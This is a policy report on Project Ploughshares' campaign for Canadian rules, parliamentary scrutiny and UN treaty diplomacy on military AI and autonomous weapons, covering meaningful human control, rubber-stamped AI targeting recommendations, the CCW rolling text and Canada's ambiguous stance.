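# Project Ploughshares' call for Canadian policy and diplomacy on military AI and autonomous weapons

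## Project Ploughshares and the rules it wants for military AI

For more than a decade, Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, has worked on the military uses of artificial intelligence and pressed the federal government to set rules for them. It wants Canada to publish a national policy on what its armed forces may do with AI, open that use to scrutiny by Parliament and the public, and lead diplomacy toward a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision.

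The institute put much of this to the House of Commons defence committee when it testified on the government's 2024 defence policy update. Openparliament.ca reproduces the testimony. The witness complained that the update used terms like "AI" and "machine learning" without much detail. The witness said Canada needed a "comprehensive framework for AI and defence", with commitments to human control and legal accountability, and should take a leading role in the international talks. Canada could write the framework alone, but a treaty depends on other governments and the procedures under which they meet.

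### The institute and its funding

Project Ploughshares belongs to the Canadian Council of Churches, has its office in Waterloo, Ontario, and turned fifty in 2026. It also works on nuclear weapons, the arms trade and space security. According to its quarterly, *The Ploughshares Monitor* (2026), individual donors, congregations, religious orders and national churches support it. It does both research and advocacy, and in 2015 it joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a legally binding ban.

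Branka Marijan, a senior researcher, writes much of what the institute publishes on AI. According to the University of Waterloo's *Branka Marijan* profile, she leads its research on the military and security implications of emerging technologies and follows United Nations disarmament meetings closely. She is also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in the same city, which published her policy brief on military AI, *Trust by Design?* (Marijan 2025). Its arguments overlap a good deal with the institute's, but CIGI publishes them as the author's own opinions, so they are evidence of what Marijan thinks and not necessarily of the institute's position.

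The Department of National Defence, one of the departments that Marijan wants clearer rules for, paid for part of this research. Her article "Military AI Puts Middle Powers to the Test", in the Summer 2026 *Monitor*, includes a note crediting Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS), the department's grant program for outside experts. The federal grants database entry *Canada's Leadership in a Complex World* records $47,090 to Project Ploughshares for a roundtable on how Canada and its allies could strengthen diplomacy on emerging technologies. That agreement ran from December 2024 to December 2025, ending months before the article appeared, so there may have been two grants.

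The terms of the Department of National Defence's grants bear on the institute's independence. According to the department's *Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS)* annual report for 2024–25, applicants must show that their proposal addresses at least one of the department's "policy challenges", which include emerging technologies. Grants for single projects are limited to $50,000 and do not recur, and 58 of 176 applications succeeded that year. The department therefore influences the choice of topics and selects the recipients, and an institute that hopes to apply again has some reason to maintain good relations with it. But the published terms give the department no control over conclusions, and the program's stated premise is that policy improves when outsiders challenge assumptions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also used MINDS money, alongside Dutch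 defence funding, for the work behind its *Responsible procurement of military AI* (2026).

Marijan's writing before and after the grant is better evidence of its influence. Her February 2023 article for Project Ploughshares, *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?*, described Canada as "largely silent" at UN meetings on autonomous weapons and said it had never released a formal position. The 2026 article, written with the department's support, still blames the weak response of middle powers (states with limited military weight but some influence over international rules, Canada among them) partly on "a failure of political will". But it proposes a different remedy. The institute's 2020 articles, which followed an instruction to Canada's foreign minister to support a ban, pressed for that ban, while the 2026 article recommends a "dual-track approach" of UN talks plus coalitions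 outside them. A decade of stalled negotiation explains that shift at least as well as a modest grant does, but some influence can't be ruled out from the public record.

### Three kinds of military AI

*The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), drawing on *New York Times* reporting, describes a Russian drone attack on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. The drone's software, trained to recognize propane tanks, chose the tanks to attack without a pilot's involvement. The drone missed, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage and no link to an operator.

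This was an autonomous weapon because people chose the gas station but software chose what to hit there. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses much the same definition in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and therefore worries that the user probably does not know whom or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Canada had no official definition when the Library of Parliament (2019) looked for one.

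It is not always clear which weapons count as autonomous. In June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian airbases in Operation Spiderweb. Marijan writes in the winter issue of Project Ploughshares' *The Ploughshares Monitor* (2025) that humans still chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish the attack after losing its radio link. A treaty would have to settle questions such as whether that counts as "selecting" a target without a human.

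In a decision-support system, by contrast, software recommends targets or actions and a person must formally approve them. In 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Marijan's 2026 CIGI article *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an investigation by *The Independent* and the monitoring group Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. The acknowledgement alone does not establish how far the software shaped the decision. This problem applies to decision-support systems generally, since they leave a clear trace of the human approval but often not of the software's influence on it.

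Larus Technologies, an Ottawa company, won an $8.3 million contract from the Department of National Defence for tactical planning software that models how an adversary is likely to behave, according to Invest Ottawa, the city's economic development agency. As described, the software does not fire weapons or nominate targets.

A treaty against weapons that attack without a human decision would cover the Zaporizhzhia drone. If a person approved the strike that killed al-Rawi, neither that treaty nor a rule requiring human approval for every strike would prohibit it. A rule for targeting software would not cover the Larus program, although a commander who trusts a bad forecast can also get people killed. A single rule for all military AI would cover all three cases, but also logistics and many other uses that governments have no intention of giving up. Marijan concedes in the winter 2025 article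 that few states will prohibit capabilities they see as the future of warfare.

According to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, governments long discussed military AI in terms of autonomous weapons, but since 2023 they have given the wider field its own attention at the UN and at the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. Project Ploughshares has requests for both autonomous weapons and the wider field. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025), it singled out decision-support systems as insufficiently addressed and asked for norms, regulations and training requirements to govern them.

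### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the idea that connects these requests. It requires a person to understand and judge a use of force and be able to stop it, not merely approve it. That person must know roughly how the system reaches its output and where it tends to fail, and must have enough time and information to disagree with it. They also need both the authority and a working way to call off an attack.

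The institute's submission uses Lavender and Gospel, targeting tools that Israel reportedly used in Gaza, to illustrate the gap between approval and control. A human technically had to approve each target, but outsiders know little about how often operators rejected a recommendation or whether they understood how the software produced it. The institute warns of "rubber-stamping". In *Trust by Design?*, Marijan cites press accounts that some operators spent roughly 20 seconds on a target, often only to confirm that it was male. If these accounts are accurate, those operators exercised very little control over what they approved. Marijan adds that Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how representative the accounts are.

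Ingvild Bode (2026), who studies human agency in military AI, calls this nominal human control. The 2026 "rolling text", the working draft of possible rules on autonomous weapons, does not use the term, but Bode thinks its measures on human judgment are meant to prevent nominal control.

To make human control more than nominal, Marijan wants operators to have the training, time, authority and institutional backing to question a recommendation. She proposes a "human agency impact assessment", adapted from a questionnaire that the Canadian government introduced in 2019 for automated decisions in its own administration. The military version could map who does which task, how heavy the operator's workload is, how the system fails, and who has explicit authority to intervene or abort. She also suggests standards requiring a human operator's "affirmative decision" before any attack on a target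 that AI has identified.

That last proposal looks like the weakest, since an operator who clicks to approve after 20 seconds has also made an affirmative decision. The assessment would do more, but it sets no thresholds for how much time is enough or how many recommendations a careful operator should be rejecting. There may be no single right number, since a crew facing an incoming missile has only seconds, but without any thresholds a defence ministry could describe almost any arrangement as meaningful.

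Governments also disagree about the word "meaningful". According to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while British doctrine accepts "meaningful human control" but ties it to "context-appropriate human involvement". "Appropriate" lets each military decide how much is enough, which helps explain why Project Ploughshares cares about the word "meaningful". In *More clarity on Canada’s views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed*, from May 2019, Project Ploughshares asked why Canada was not openly supporting meaningful human control. Eight months later, in *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*, it called the word "meaningful" key.

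### How states make rules

There are at least five ways to turn such a standard into a rule. One is through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 UN framework treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

| Kind of rule | Who decides | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| National policy | One government | Its own forces, through orders and directives; a later government can rewrite it |
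| Voluntary declaration | Each state that chooses to endorse it | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution | UN member states, by majority vote and without a veto | No, though it carries political weight |
| CCW protocol | The CCW's member states, by consensus | Yes, for states that accept the protocol |
| Separate treaty | The states that negotiate it, under procedures they agree on | Yes, for states that join |

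The United States has had a national policy of this kind since 2012, a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons that it updated in January 2023. It also drafted the best-known voluntary declaration, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military AI, which more than 60 countries endorsed. Marijan sees no sign that the current US administration intends to support the declaration, and because it is voluntary, the United States can abandon it without legal consequences.

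General Assembly resolutions create no duty to disarm or show restraint, even when they pass by very large majorities. Resolution 79/62, on lethal autonomous weapons, passed 166 to 3, according to the Canadian policy magazine Policy Options (2025). *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, makes a fair case that such resolutions are still useful. The Assembly's first resolution on AI and nuclear risk, in 2025, was non-binding but brought worries about escalation and loss of human control into a formal forum.

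Only a CCW protocol or a separate treaty would be binding. The main difference between them is that the CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state objects. This is slightly looser than unanimity, because no state has to vote yes, but a single government can still block any decision. Marijan writes that the rule has in effect given every delegation a veto, which Russia has used "enthusiastically" while others "quietly welcomed the cover". The *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that by March 2026 more than 70 states supported negotiations based on the rolling text. That is over half the parties to the convention, enough to have carried the proposal by a simple majority vote.

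The consensus rule applies at the drafting stage too. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* records that the Group of Governmental Experts, the body of CCW states that produces the rolling text, had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". Even a fully agreed draft could therefore have become a protocol, a declaration or nothing. The next opportunity to start negotiating a protocol was the CCW review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, as AFP's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) had previewed. The conference extended the talks without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

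The governments best able to build autonomous weapons are more likely to stay in a forum that requires consensus, because nobody can outvote them there, and a rule they accepted would cover the arsenals that matter most. States that leave to write their own treaty are betting that it will be worth having even if those governments don't join. Kianna Low-A-Chee, a research assistant at the institute, argues in the winter 2025 *Monitor* that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions succeeded because like-minded states didn't let the need for consensus stop them from negotiating. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

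### Main interventions, 2019–2026

- 9 May 2019: *More clarity on Canada’s views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed*
- 28 January 2020: *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*
- 16 March 2020: *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy priority*
- 4 January 2021: *Canada’s efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*
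- 25 March 2021: *We need to restart talks on regulating autonomous weapons—now*
- 6 June 2022: *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons*
- 16 February 2023: *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?*
- 27 May 2024: *Submission on autonomous weapons systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*
- 9 December 2024: *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*
- 10 April 2025: *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* on AI in the military domain
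- Winter 2025: *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*
- Spring 2026: *The Autonomous Conductor?*
- Summer 2026: *Military AI Puts Middle Powers to the Test*

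## A published policy and scrutiny by Parliament

Branka Marijan testified to the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence on 7 November 2024. She called the 2024 defence policy update a "welcome step" toward transparency, despite its vagueness about AI. According to the transcript, *Evidence Number 125* (2024), she recommended that the government strengthen diplomatic capacity and collaboration between departments, take a broader view of security when it considers climate change, and give more guidance on deploying new technologies in defence.

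Only the last of these is directly about AI, and it is a single line, but the rest of the testimony gives more detail. Besides the framework for AI and defence, Marijan wanted Canada to state more precisely its terms for working with allies who may deploy autonomous weapons. When the Conservative MP James Bezan asked what guardrails the Department of National Defence needed against biased software, she answered that the department should specify which systems it would use and for what. Software that helps with recruiting raises different concerns from software that helps with targeting. She said there were no policies on "which systems are permissible and which are not". The department had consulted her on its AI strategy, but she thought the result was "more of a guidance or vision document".

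Those answers are more useful than the recommendation itself because they describe what the department could write: a list of systems, the permitted uses of each, and the people who decide and answer for the result. The terms for working with allies would be harder to write. An ally's software might recommend a target for a Canadian aircraft to attack. If Canada requires its own people to understand that recommendation, it needs either the ally's data on how often the software errs or a Canadian officer with the authority to refuse. Marijan didn't tell the committee which she would prefer.

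She also asked rather little of Parliament that day. She urged MPs to consider bias in AI systems and said that joining the technology arm of AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, was a matter for political debate. Others have proposed more specific checks. Nishtha Gupta, a master's student in public policy, argued in Policy Options for a public directive on military AI and for independent reviews when a system fails. Hunt, writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, wants a national law against developing, producing or using autonomous weapons. A law would give Parliament the decision and make that decision harder for a later government to reverse, but the one Hunt proposes would not cover decision-support systems.

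### Canada's stated position

Project Ploughshares complained in 2023 that Canada had never released a formal position on autonomous weapons. That complaint is now overstated, at least regarding Canada's policy for its own forces.

In its 2017 defence policy, the government promised "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal capabilities. Project Ploughshares objected in 2019 that the government had not explained how it would determine what was appropriate, or ruled out cases where no human involvement would be considered appropriate. It also quoted a rear admiral, Casper Donovan, who said the navy was not pursuing AI connected to the use of weapons. Donovan said there was "clearly a red line", although the navy had never explicitly told itself so, and an unwritten limit is hard for Parliament to scrutinize.

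The Department of National Defence's (2024) AI strategy is firmer than the defence policy published seven years earlier: "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop." At that year's summit on responsible military AI in Seoul, where Canada endorsed the outcome document, then defence minister Bill Blair similarly said AI should be used to improve the work of military personnel "but not to replace it", according to the radio station CKOM. In 2025 the Government of Canada told the UN, in *Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, that human control and oversight were central to responsible use. That October, Global Affairs Canada (2025) fully supported a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI.

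Canada's position is that a human must take part in any use of lethal force, but this principle does not commit it to a position on a treaty. The July 2026 *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* still describes Canada's stance in the Geneva talks as "studied ambiguity". The principle is also too vague for an outsider to tell whether a commander has broken it, since even a hasty approval involves a human.

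According to Gupta, the Canadian military already conducts legal reviews of new weapons using Geneva Convention guidelines. These reviews determine whether forces can use a weapon in accordance with international law, and Gupta wants them to define and quantify the required human control before the military buys anything. That would help, but the procedure is poorly suited to software. A program that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, and a supplier can update the program and change how it behaves after the legal review.

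In its strategy, the department acknowledges that Treasury Board policy, which governs automated decisions elsewhere in the federal government, may not cover some defence uses, and that the gap between the technology and the rules will widen. Where no rule exists, the heads of the department's main branches are supposed to work out guidance together. The department also promised ethics principles, a risk framework and a directive assigning responsibilities and deadlines. Marijan asked which systems are permissible, and these documents are the most likely to contain that information. Publishing them, with deletions where necessary, would meet much of her request with little effort.

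Legislation would be a bigger step. BetaKit's opinion article *The quiet militarization of Canadian AI* criticizes Canada for having no law on AI or on autonomous weapons. The national AI strategy of June 2026 seems unlikely to help much if, as CIGI's *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* argues, it largely treats AI as a domestic economic challenge.

### How approval becomes a rubber stamp

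Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, is one cause of the rubber-stamping that the institute warned the UN about, and it gets worse under time pressure. In The Ploughshares Monitor's spring issue, *Canada in the Crosswinds* (2026), Marijan adds that people prefer to act even when doing nothing would turn out better, a related tendency that the researchers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey have described. She also cites researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, who found that a system offering only one or a few options makes it hard to choose another. A reviewer who sees a recommended target is in that position, with a pending action on the screen and little sign of what the software left out.

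In its submission, Project Ploughshares asks for training that counters automation bias. The Canadian government seems to agree that this bias is a problem, since it said in its own submission that it hoped future UN resolutions would go further on automation bias and operators' overreliance on AI. But its public rules for its own forces barely address the problem.

Training won't help much if the reviewer has no time. In a hypothetical case, one reviewer receives 120 target recommendations an hour, which leaves at most 30 seconds for each. If a careful check takes five minutes, one person can do only 12 an hour, so the unit needs ten reviewers or must accept a tenth as many recommendations.

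Suppose testing has shown that 10 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, the rate Gupta gives for Israel's Lavender system. That makes 12 wrong recommendations an hour. According to the unit's logs, the reviewer rejects 2 per cent of all recommendations, or between two and three an hour. Even if every rejection is correct, the reviewer is approving more than nine wrong targets an hour. These rates are enough to show that the review is failing, even if nobody knows which approvals were wrong.

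An outside body could then subtract the rejection rate from the error rate to get the smallest possible share of recommendations that were wrong but got through anyway. The true share could be higher, because reviewers also reject good recommendations by mistake. The error rate in a real war may also be quite different from the one in testing. For these reasons, a high rejection rate would prove little, but a very low one would still be a clear warning.

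Marijan told Reevely (2026) that Israeli forces went from about 100 targets a year to 100 a day (*For Canada, the march of the killer robots*). Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop often have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on. But he had only one apparent attack to assess, rather than a queue of decisions to work through.

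### What a policy could require

The table below lists possible rules against rubber-stamping. Marijan has asked for rules on permitted uses, operator training and enough time to question a recommendation. Gupta proposed that suppliers hand over event logs and records of model versions. The other entries are illustrations, not demands by Project Ploughshares.

| Stage | What the policy could require | What Parliament could check |
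|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A stated purpose, a list of forbidden uses, and a supplier's duty to provide logs and model versions | Whether contracts include these terms, and who approved any exceptions |
| Testing | Error rates for software and operators working together at the expected pace; a new legal review after major updates | Whether testing came before deployment, and what it found |
| Use | Trained reviewers, a limit on recommendations per reviewer, and a named officer who can stop an attack | Whether actual workloads stayed within the limit |
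| Reporting | Yearly totals of recommendations, rejections and suspected civilian harm | Whether rejection rates are plausible given the error rates |

The defence committee could examine much of this in public. Secret figures could go to the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, whose members hold security clearances. It reports to the prime minister, who can have sensitive passages removed before Parliament sees the report. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent expert body, could also review them. The defence department promised in its AI strategy to respond to guidance from both bodies. Because their mandates concern national security and intelligence, it would be sensible to assign them military targeting explicitly.

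Parliament's requests for information can also go unanswered. In the last Parliament, the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence wrote "Rebuilding Trust", a report on transparency and accountability in the department and the armed forces. The government had not tabled a response, so the committee readopted the report in the current Parliament and again requested a comprehensive one, according to minutes published as *NDDN Committee Meeting*. The prorogation of early 2025 may partly explain the missing response. Still, a policy that requires yearly figures would be more dependable than one that leaves MPs to request them.

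### Company contracts in place of public rules

Where the state has no clear rules, a supplier's contract can set the limits. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such systems were not reliable enough and would endanger troops and civilians. Reevely reported in March 2026 that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk and ordering military contractors to stop doing business with it.

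Anthropic's refusal covered autonomous weapons but not decision support, and the US military was reportedly using Claude at the time to choose and prioritize targets in Iran. Reevely notes that it was unclear whether those targets included a girls' school where, according to local authorities, at least 168 people died.

Reevely also asked Cohere, a Toronto AI company seeking defence business, whether it would insist on contract terms that kept its tools out of autonomous weapons. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said Cohere worked with allied governments "operating under established legal, regulatory, and oversight systems". For Canadian military AI, that means relying on rules that Marijan considers too thin. A company's refusal can help by delaying a use that its engineers think unsafe, but a government can look for a more willing supplier, and the public may never see the agreed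 terms.

### The Defence Industrial Strategy

Canada is about to buy much more of this technology. On 17 February 2026 the government released a Defence Industrial Strategy that aims to source 70 per cent of defence procurement from Canadian suppliers within ten years and to raise arms exports by 50 per cent. In July it launched an initiative to speed up the development and deployment of AI-enabled drones and robotic systems for the military and coast guard. OECD's *Canada Launches Defence Drone Initiative for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2026) lists the initiative as a possible future hazard.

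The industrial strategy relies heavily on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Marijan and Jessica Stewart, a fellow at the Canadian Maritime Security Network, criticize this in The Ploughshares Monitor's summer issue, *Canada’s Moon Moment* (2026). They accept that the approach is "not irrational", since a sensor or a logistics program can serve both markets. But they object that Ottawa is funding innovation before deciding which capabilities it needs, what values should constrain them and who will be accountable when they fail. They ask whether the priority is Arctic surveillance, intelligence-sharing within NATO or high-intensity deterrence, and think the government is trying to do everything at once.

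Marijan and Stewart also worry about civilian infrastructure. On 1 March 2026, drones reportedly targeted three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. If armed forces run their AI on commercial cloud services, an enemy has a reason to attack data centres that hospitals and banks may also depend on. A procurement policy could require the department to consider this before it signs a cloud contract, although Marijan and Stewart don't go into that much detail.

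Their argument is good on the missing priorities and weaker on what to cut. They criticize an "everything, everywhere" posture, yet they want the strategy to support climate resilience, food security and peacebuilding as well. Their call for more openness proposes sustained dialogue between defence, industry, academia and civil society, but leaves out Parliament, which has to approve the money.

A policy for the Canadian Armed Forces would not bind foreign buyers of Canadian-made AI. Kelsey Gallagher, who works on the arms trade at the institute, writes in the same issue that the strategy mentions export controls only in passing, in connection with faster permits. Most military exports to the United States already receive no case-by-case human rights assessment.

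The defence committee has begun to examine the strategy. The minutes of another *NDDN Committee Meeting* show that it agreed to invite the minister for at least two hours. The House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence's *Evidence Number 036* (2026) records a hearing in May for a study of the strategy's impact. MPs could use that study to ask which uses of AI the department will refuse to fund.

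Project Ploughshares also reaches officials through Global Affairs Canada's annual consultations with civil society on arms control and disarmament. The January 2026 meeting took place days after Prime Minister Mark Carney said in Davos that countries could no longer take the rules-based order for granted. Jessica West, a senior researcher at the institute, found the discussion more candid than many formal disarmament meetings and thought it showed an opening for middle powers. Marijan left convinced that Canada must invest in diplomacy and in specialized expertise in government and civil society. That was close to her first recommendation in 2024, and the institute would presumably benefit from such spending. Neither West nor Marijan mentions a government commitment on military AI in their accounts in the spring *Monitor*. A parliamentary hearing at least produces a transcript that people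 can quote to the minister.

### Secrecy, commanders and the United States

Publishing a policy would give adversaries some information. If Canada announced that each reviewer handles no more than 12 recommendations an hour, an enemy could try to overwhelm reviewers with decoys. That is a good reason to keep the number secret, but the government could still disclose that a limit exists, who sets it and who checks it. The Pentagon's public directive has not stopped the United States from becoming what Marijan described to the committee as the "absolute leader" in defence applications of AI.

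The concern about commanders is mostly about speed. Daniel Araya, a senior fellow at CIGI, told Reevely that AI is too fast and too useful for armies to keep humans in the loop, so automated war is inevitable. He considers this bad and wants international limits. According to the CDA Institute (2026), participants in a December 2025 workshop supported by the defence department discussed how a gap in autonomous capabilities would hurt Canada, as well as ethical concerns about lethal force. Leah West, a former Canadian Forces officer who teaches at Carleton University, points out that automated systems already defend ships from incoming fire with little controversy, because only combatants are in range. A policy could allow such defences and still require slower review for a strike in a city.

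West thinks the existing laws of war provide enough accountability, since whoever authorizes a strike or hands the decision to an AI is responsible, even without knowing how the system works. But this seems to be as much an argument for a published policy as against one. West recalls initialing a strike order and says an officer has "got to feel confident". An officer with 30 seconds per target bears the same responsibility with little basis for confidence. A limit on workload would protect that officer as well as the people on the ground.

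Working with the United States is the most difficult of the three. The department warns in its AI strategy that Canada could lose "credibility and relevance as a fighting force" if it can't keep pace with its allies. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a speech in which Hegseth called for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". A strict Canadian rule could keep Canadian forces out of some joint operations, or require error data that Washington won't share. Even the policy brief urging Canada to take a stand calls Canada's ambiguity "understandable".

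Ambiguity, though, leaves an officer in an allied headquarters to deal with the conflict when a recommendation arrives. The department's strategy already instructs operational authorities to pay additional attention to AI-enabled information from allies, so that its use conforms to Canadian law and policy. A published policy could state when a Canadian must refuse to act on such information, and Parliament could ask the minister each year how often Canadians had refused.

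## The call for Canada to lead treaty talks at the UN

In December 2019, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau sent the new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, a mandate letter listing what he was expected to do. One instruction, quoted in Mines Action Canada's *CCW from a distance*, was to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons systems.

This was a marked change from a month earlier, when the Government of Canada (2019) told the CCW's annual meeting that legal debate about autonomous weapons should centre on compliance with international humanitarian law, the existing law on the conduct of war. It had not asked for a ban. Most of Canada's allies preferred voluntary measures such as codes of conduct, as Marijan later wrote for Project Ploughshares, so the instruction would have set Canada apart.

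On 16 March 2020 the institute published two articles. In one, Cesar Jaramillo, then its executive director, called the new priority a "welcome shift". In the other, Marijan explained how Canada could "get up to speed" on the ban. In June 2022 Marijan wrote an article headlined "No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons". The following February she wrote that the government had never implemented the mandate and that Canada had been largely silent in Geneva.

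### Canada's conduct in Geneva

Marijan had been watching Canada in these discussions for eight years when she complained that it very rarely made statements or questioned experts. *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a speakers' list from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, shows that Canada spoke on 2 December 2021, but one speech does little to rebut her judgment about eight years.

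The complaint is out of date. Canada spoke at the talks that followed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It spoke at least five times at the expert group's session in March 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That put Canada roughly tenth among the 49 countries that spoke, just behind Britain and ahead of France. Law professor Craig Martin's *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons* (July 2026) also credits Canada with working papers on algorithmic bias and on basing regulation on humanitarian law.

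The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, so Canada could not give its speech. The Government of Canada (2025) filed the speech as a working paper instead, and said it regretted having to. In the paper, Canada praised the expert group's "incremental progress" and asked states to ensure "meaningful human control where it is required" to uphold humanitarian law, but did not call for a treaty. Canada accepted the institute's preferred term, "meaningful human control", but the qualifier "where it is required" leaves open which weapons and which decisions need such control.

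The charge that Canada dropped the mandate has held up better than the charge that it was silent. Martin writes that Canada has voiced support for banning fully autonomous weapons but avoided concrete support for negotiating new binding rules. The Government of Canada's *Statement by Canada* (2025), delivered to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, says the government is "encouraged" by the expert group's progress and that autonomous weapons must comply with humanitarian law, but does not mention a ban.

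In 2023 Marijan could not tell whether the 2019 instruction still applied to Mélanie Joly, by then foreign minister. In May 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney issued a single mandate letter to the whole cabinet, and autonomous weapons were not among its seven priorities. The institute would therefore struggle to present the 2019 letter as current policy, though it can still cite the letter as a broken promise.

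The word "fully" also weakened the instruction from the start. A minister can sincerely support a ban on fully autonomous weapons and define them so narrowly that the ban covers nothing anyone is building. Someone in government had to define the phrase, and that work would have fallen to analysts at Global Affairs Canada and the Department of National Defence. Marijan thought the absence of political direction was making their work harder.

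### What the treaty would contain

In "The Machines Aren't Waiting", from the winter 2025 *Monitor*, Marijan describes a two-tier approach that would clearly prohibit some systems and regulate others to varying degrees, rather than an outright ban. She credits the CCW as an "incubator" that helped states reach a shared understanding that both tiers are necessary.

Marijan does not say in the article where the line between the tiers should fall. The International Committee of the Red Cross made the best-known attempt to draw that line in 2021, when it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand and predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limiting the kinds of targets, the duration and area of operation, and use near civilians. It also recommended requiring human supervision with the ability to intervene.

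The drone that attacked propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia shows why the second tier matters. Its software targeted objects, so a ban on targeting people would not have covered it. A ban on unpredictable weapons might have, but Russia could have argued that the drone worked as intended. The rules on civilians and supervision would have been much harder to evade, since people were sheltering nearby and investigators found no link to an operator.

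A treaty like this would not cover decision-support systems, which the institute addressed separately at the UN. Its May 2024 submission was about autonomous weapons, and its April 2025 submission was about military AI more broadly.

Marijan wrote that the best the talks might produce in 2026 was a framework that kept humans legally and ethically responsible "even as their control grows thinner". Her expectation may have been realistic, but such a framework falls short of the meaningful human control that the institute asks for.

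### The rolling text and Martin's argument

The expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on its draft and adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described the contents at a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript, they include:

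- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system
- prohibitions and regulations connected with humanitarian law
- a requirement of human judgment and control, with details of how people exercise it
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that its use and likely effects can be understood
- measures on responsibility and accountability

Project Ploughshares has asked for much of this, and Martin argues that Canada has too. Canada insists on meaningful human control and compliance with humanitarian law, and the text was designed to secure both, so Martin concludes that Canada should support negotiations based on it. Martin adds that Canada's history of humanitarian treaty-making puts it in a good position to help shape the rules.

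Martin's argument is persuasive on the content of the rules, but a government can agree with a rule and still not want to be bound by it. Canada could accept every paragraph as a guideline, which is roughly what the United States says it wants. Martin's argument requires Canada to explain what it would lose if the same words became law, and it may be able to do so.

Martin was also writing in July, before the text got weaker. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. American and Russian representatives did much of this, according to Magnus Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). The September version should be easier for a cautious government to accept than the one Martin recommended, but also less valuable.

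### The case for ambiguity

There is a decent case for Canada's ambiguity. In a forum where any state can block a decision, governments that both sides will talk to are useful. Marijan herself thinks middle powers have a history of "bridging divides". A country that has sided with the pro-treaty states may find it harder to win American support, and Canada has more reason than most to avoid a quarrel with the United States over defence.

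A treaty that Russia refused to join would also restrain Canada without restraining Russia. Canada has recently seen that this kind of imbalance can lead members to leave a treaty. In its October 2025 statement, it regretted the first withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention, the landmine treaty it championed in the 1990s, and attributed them to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and threats against its neighbours. Latvia, a frontline ally where Canada leads a NATO brigade, was among the countries that withdrew. Canadian officials could reasonably hesitate to sponsor another humanitarian treaty after these withdrawals.

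Canada has little to show for keeping its options open. Its working papers are a contribution, but it has brokered no well-known compromise between the two camps. NATO membership doesn't require this much caution either. Belgium co-sponsored a proposal for treaty negotiations in October 2026, and Norway called for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", as reported in Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Neither country is as closely tied to American forces as Canada, which shares its air defence with the United States, but both also have to consider their allies.

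### Votes and joint statements

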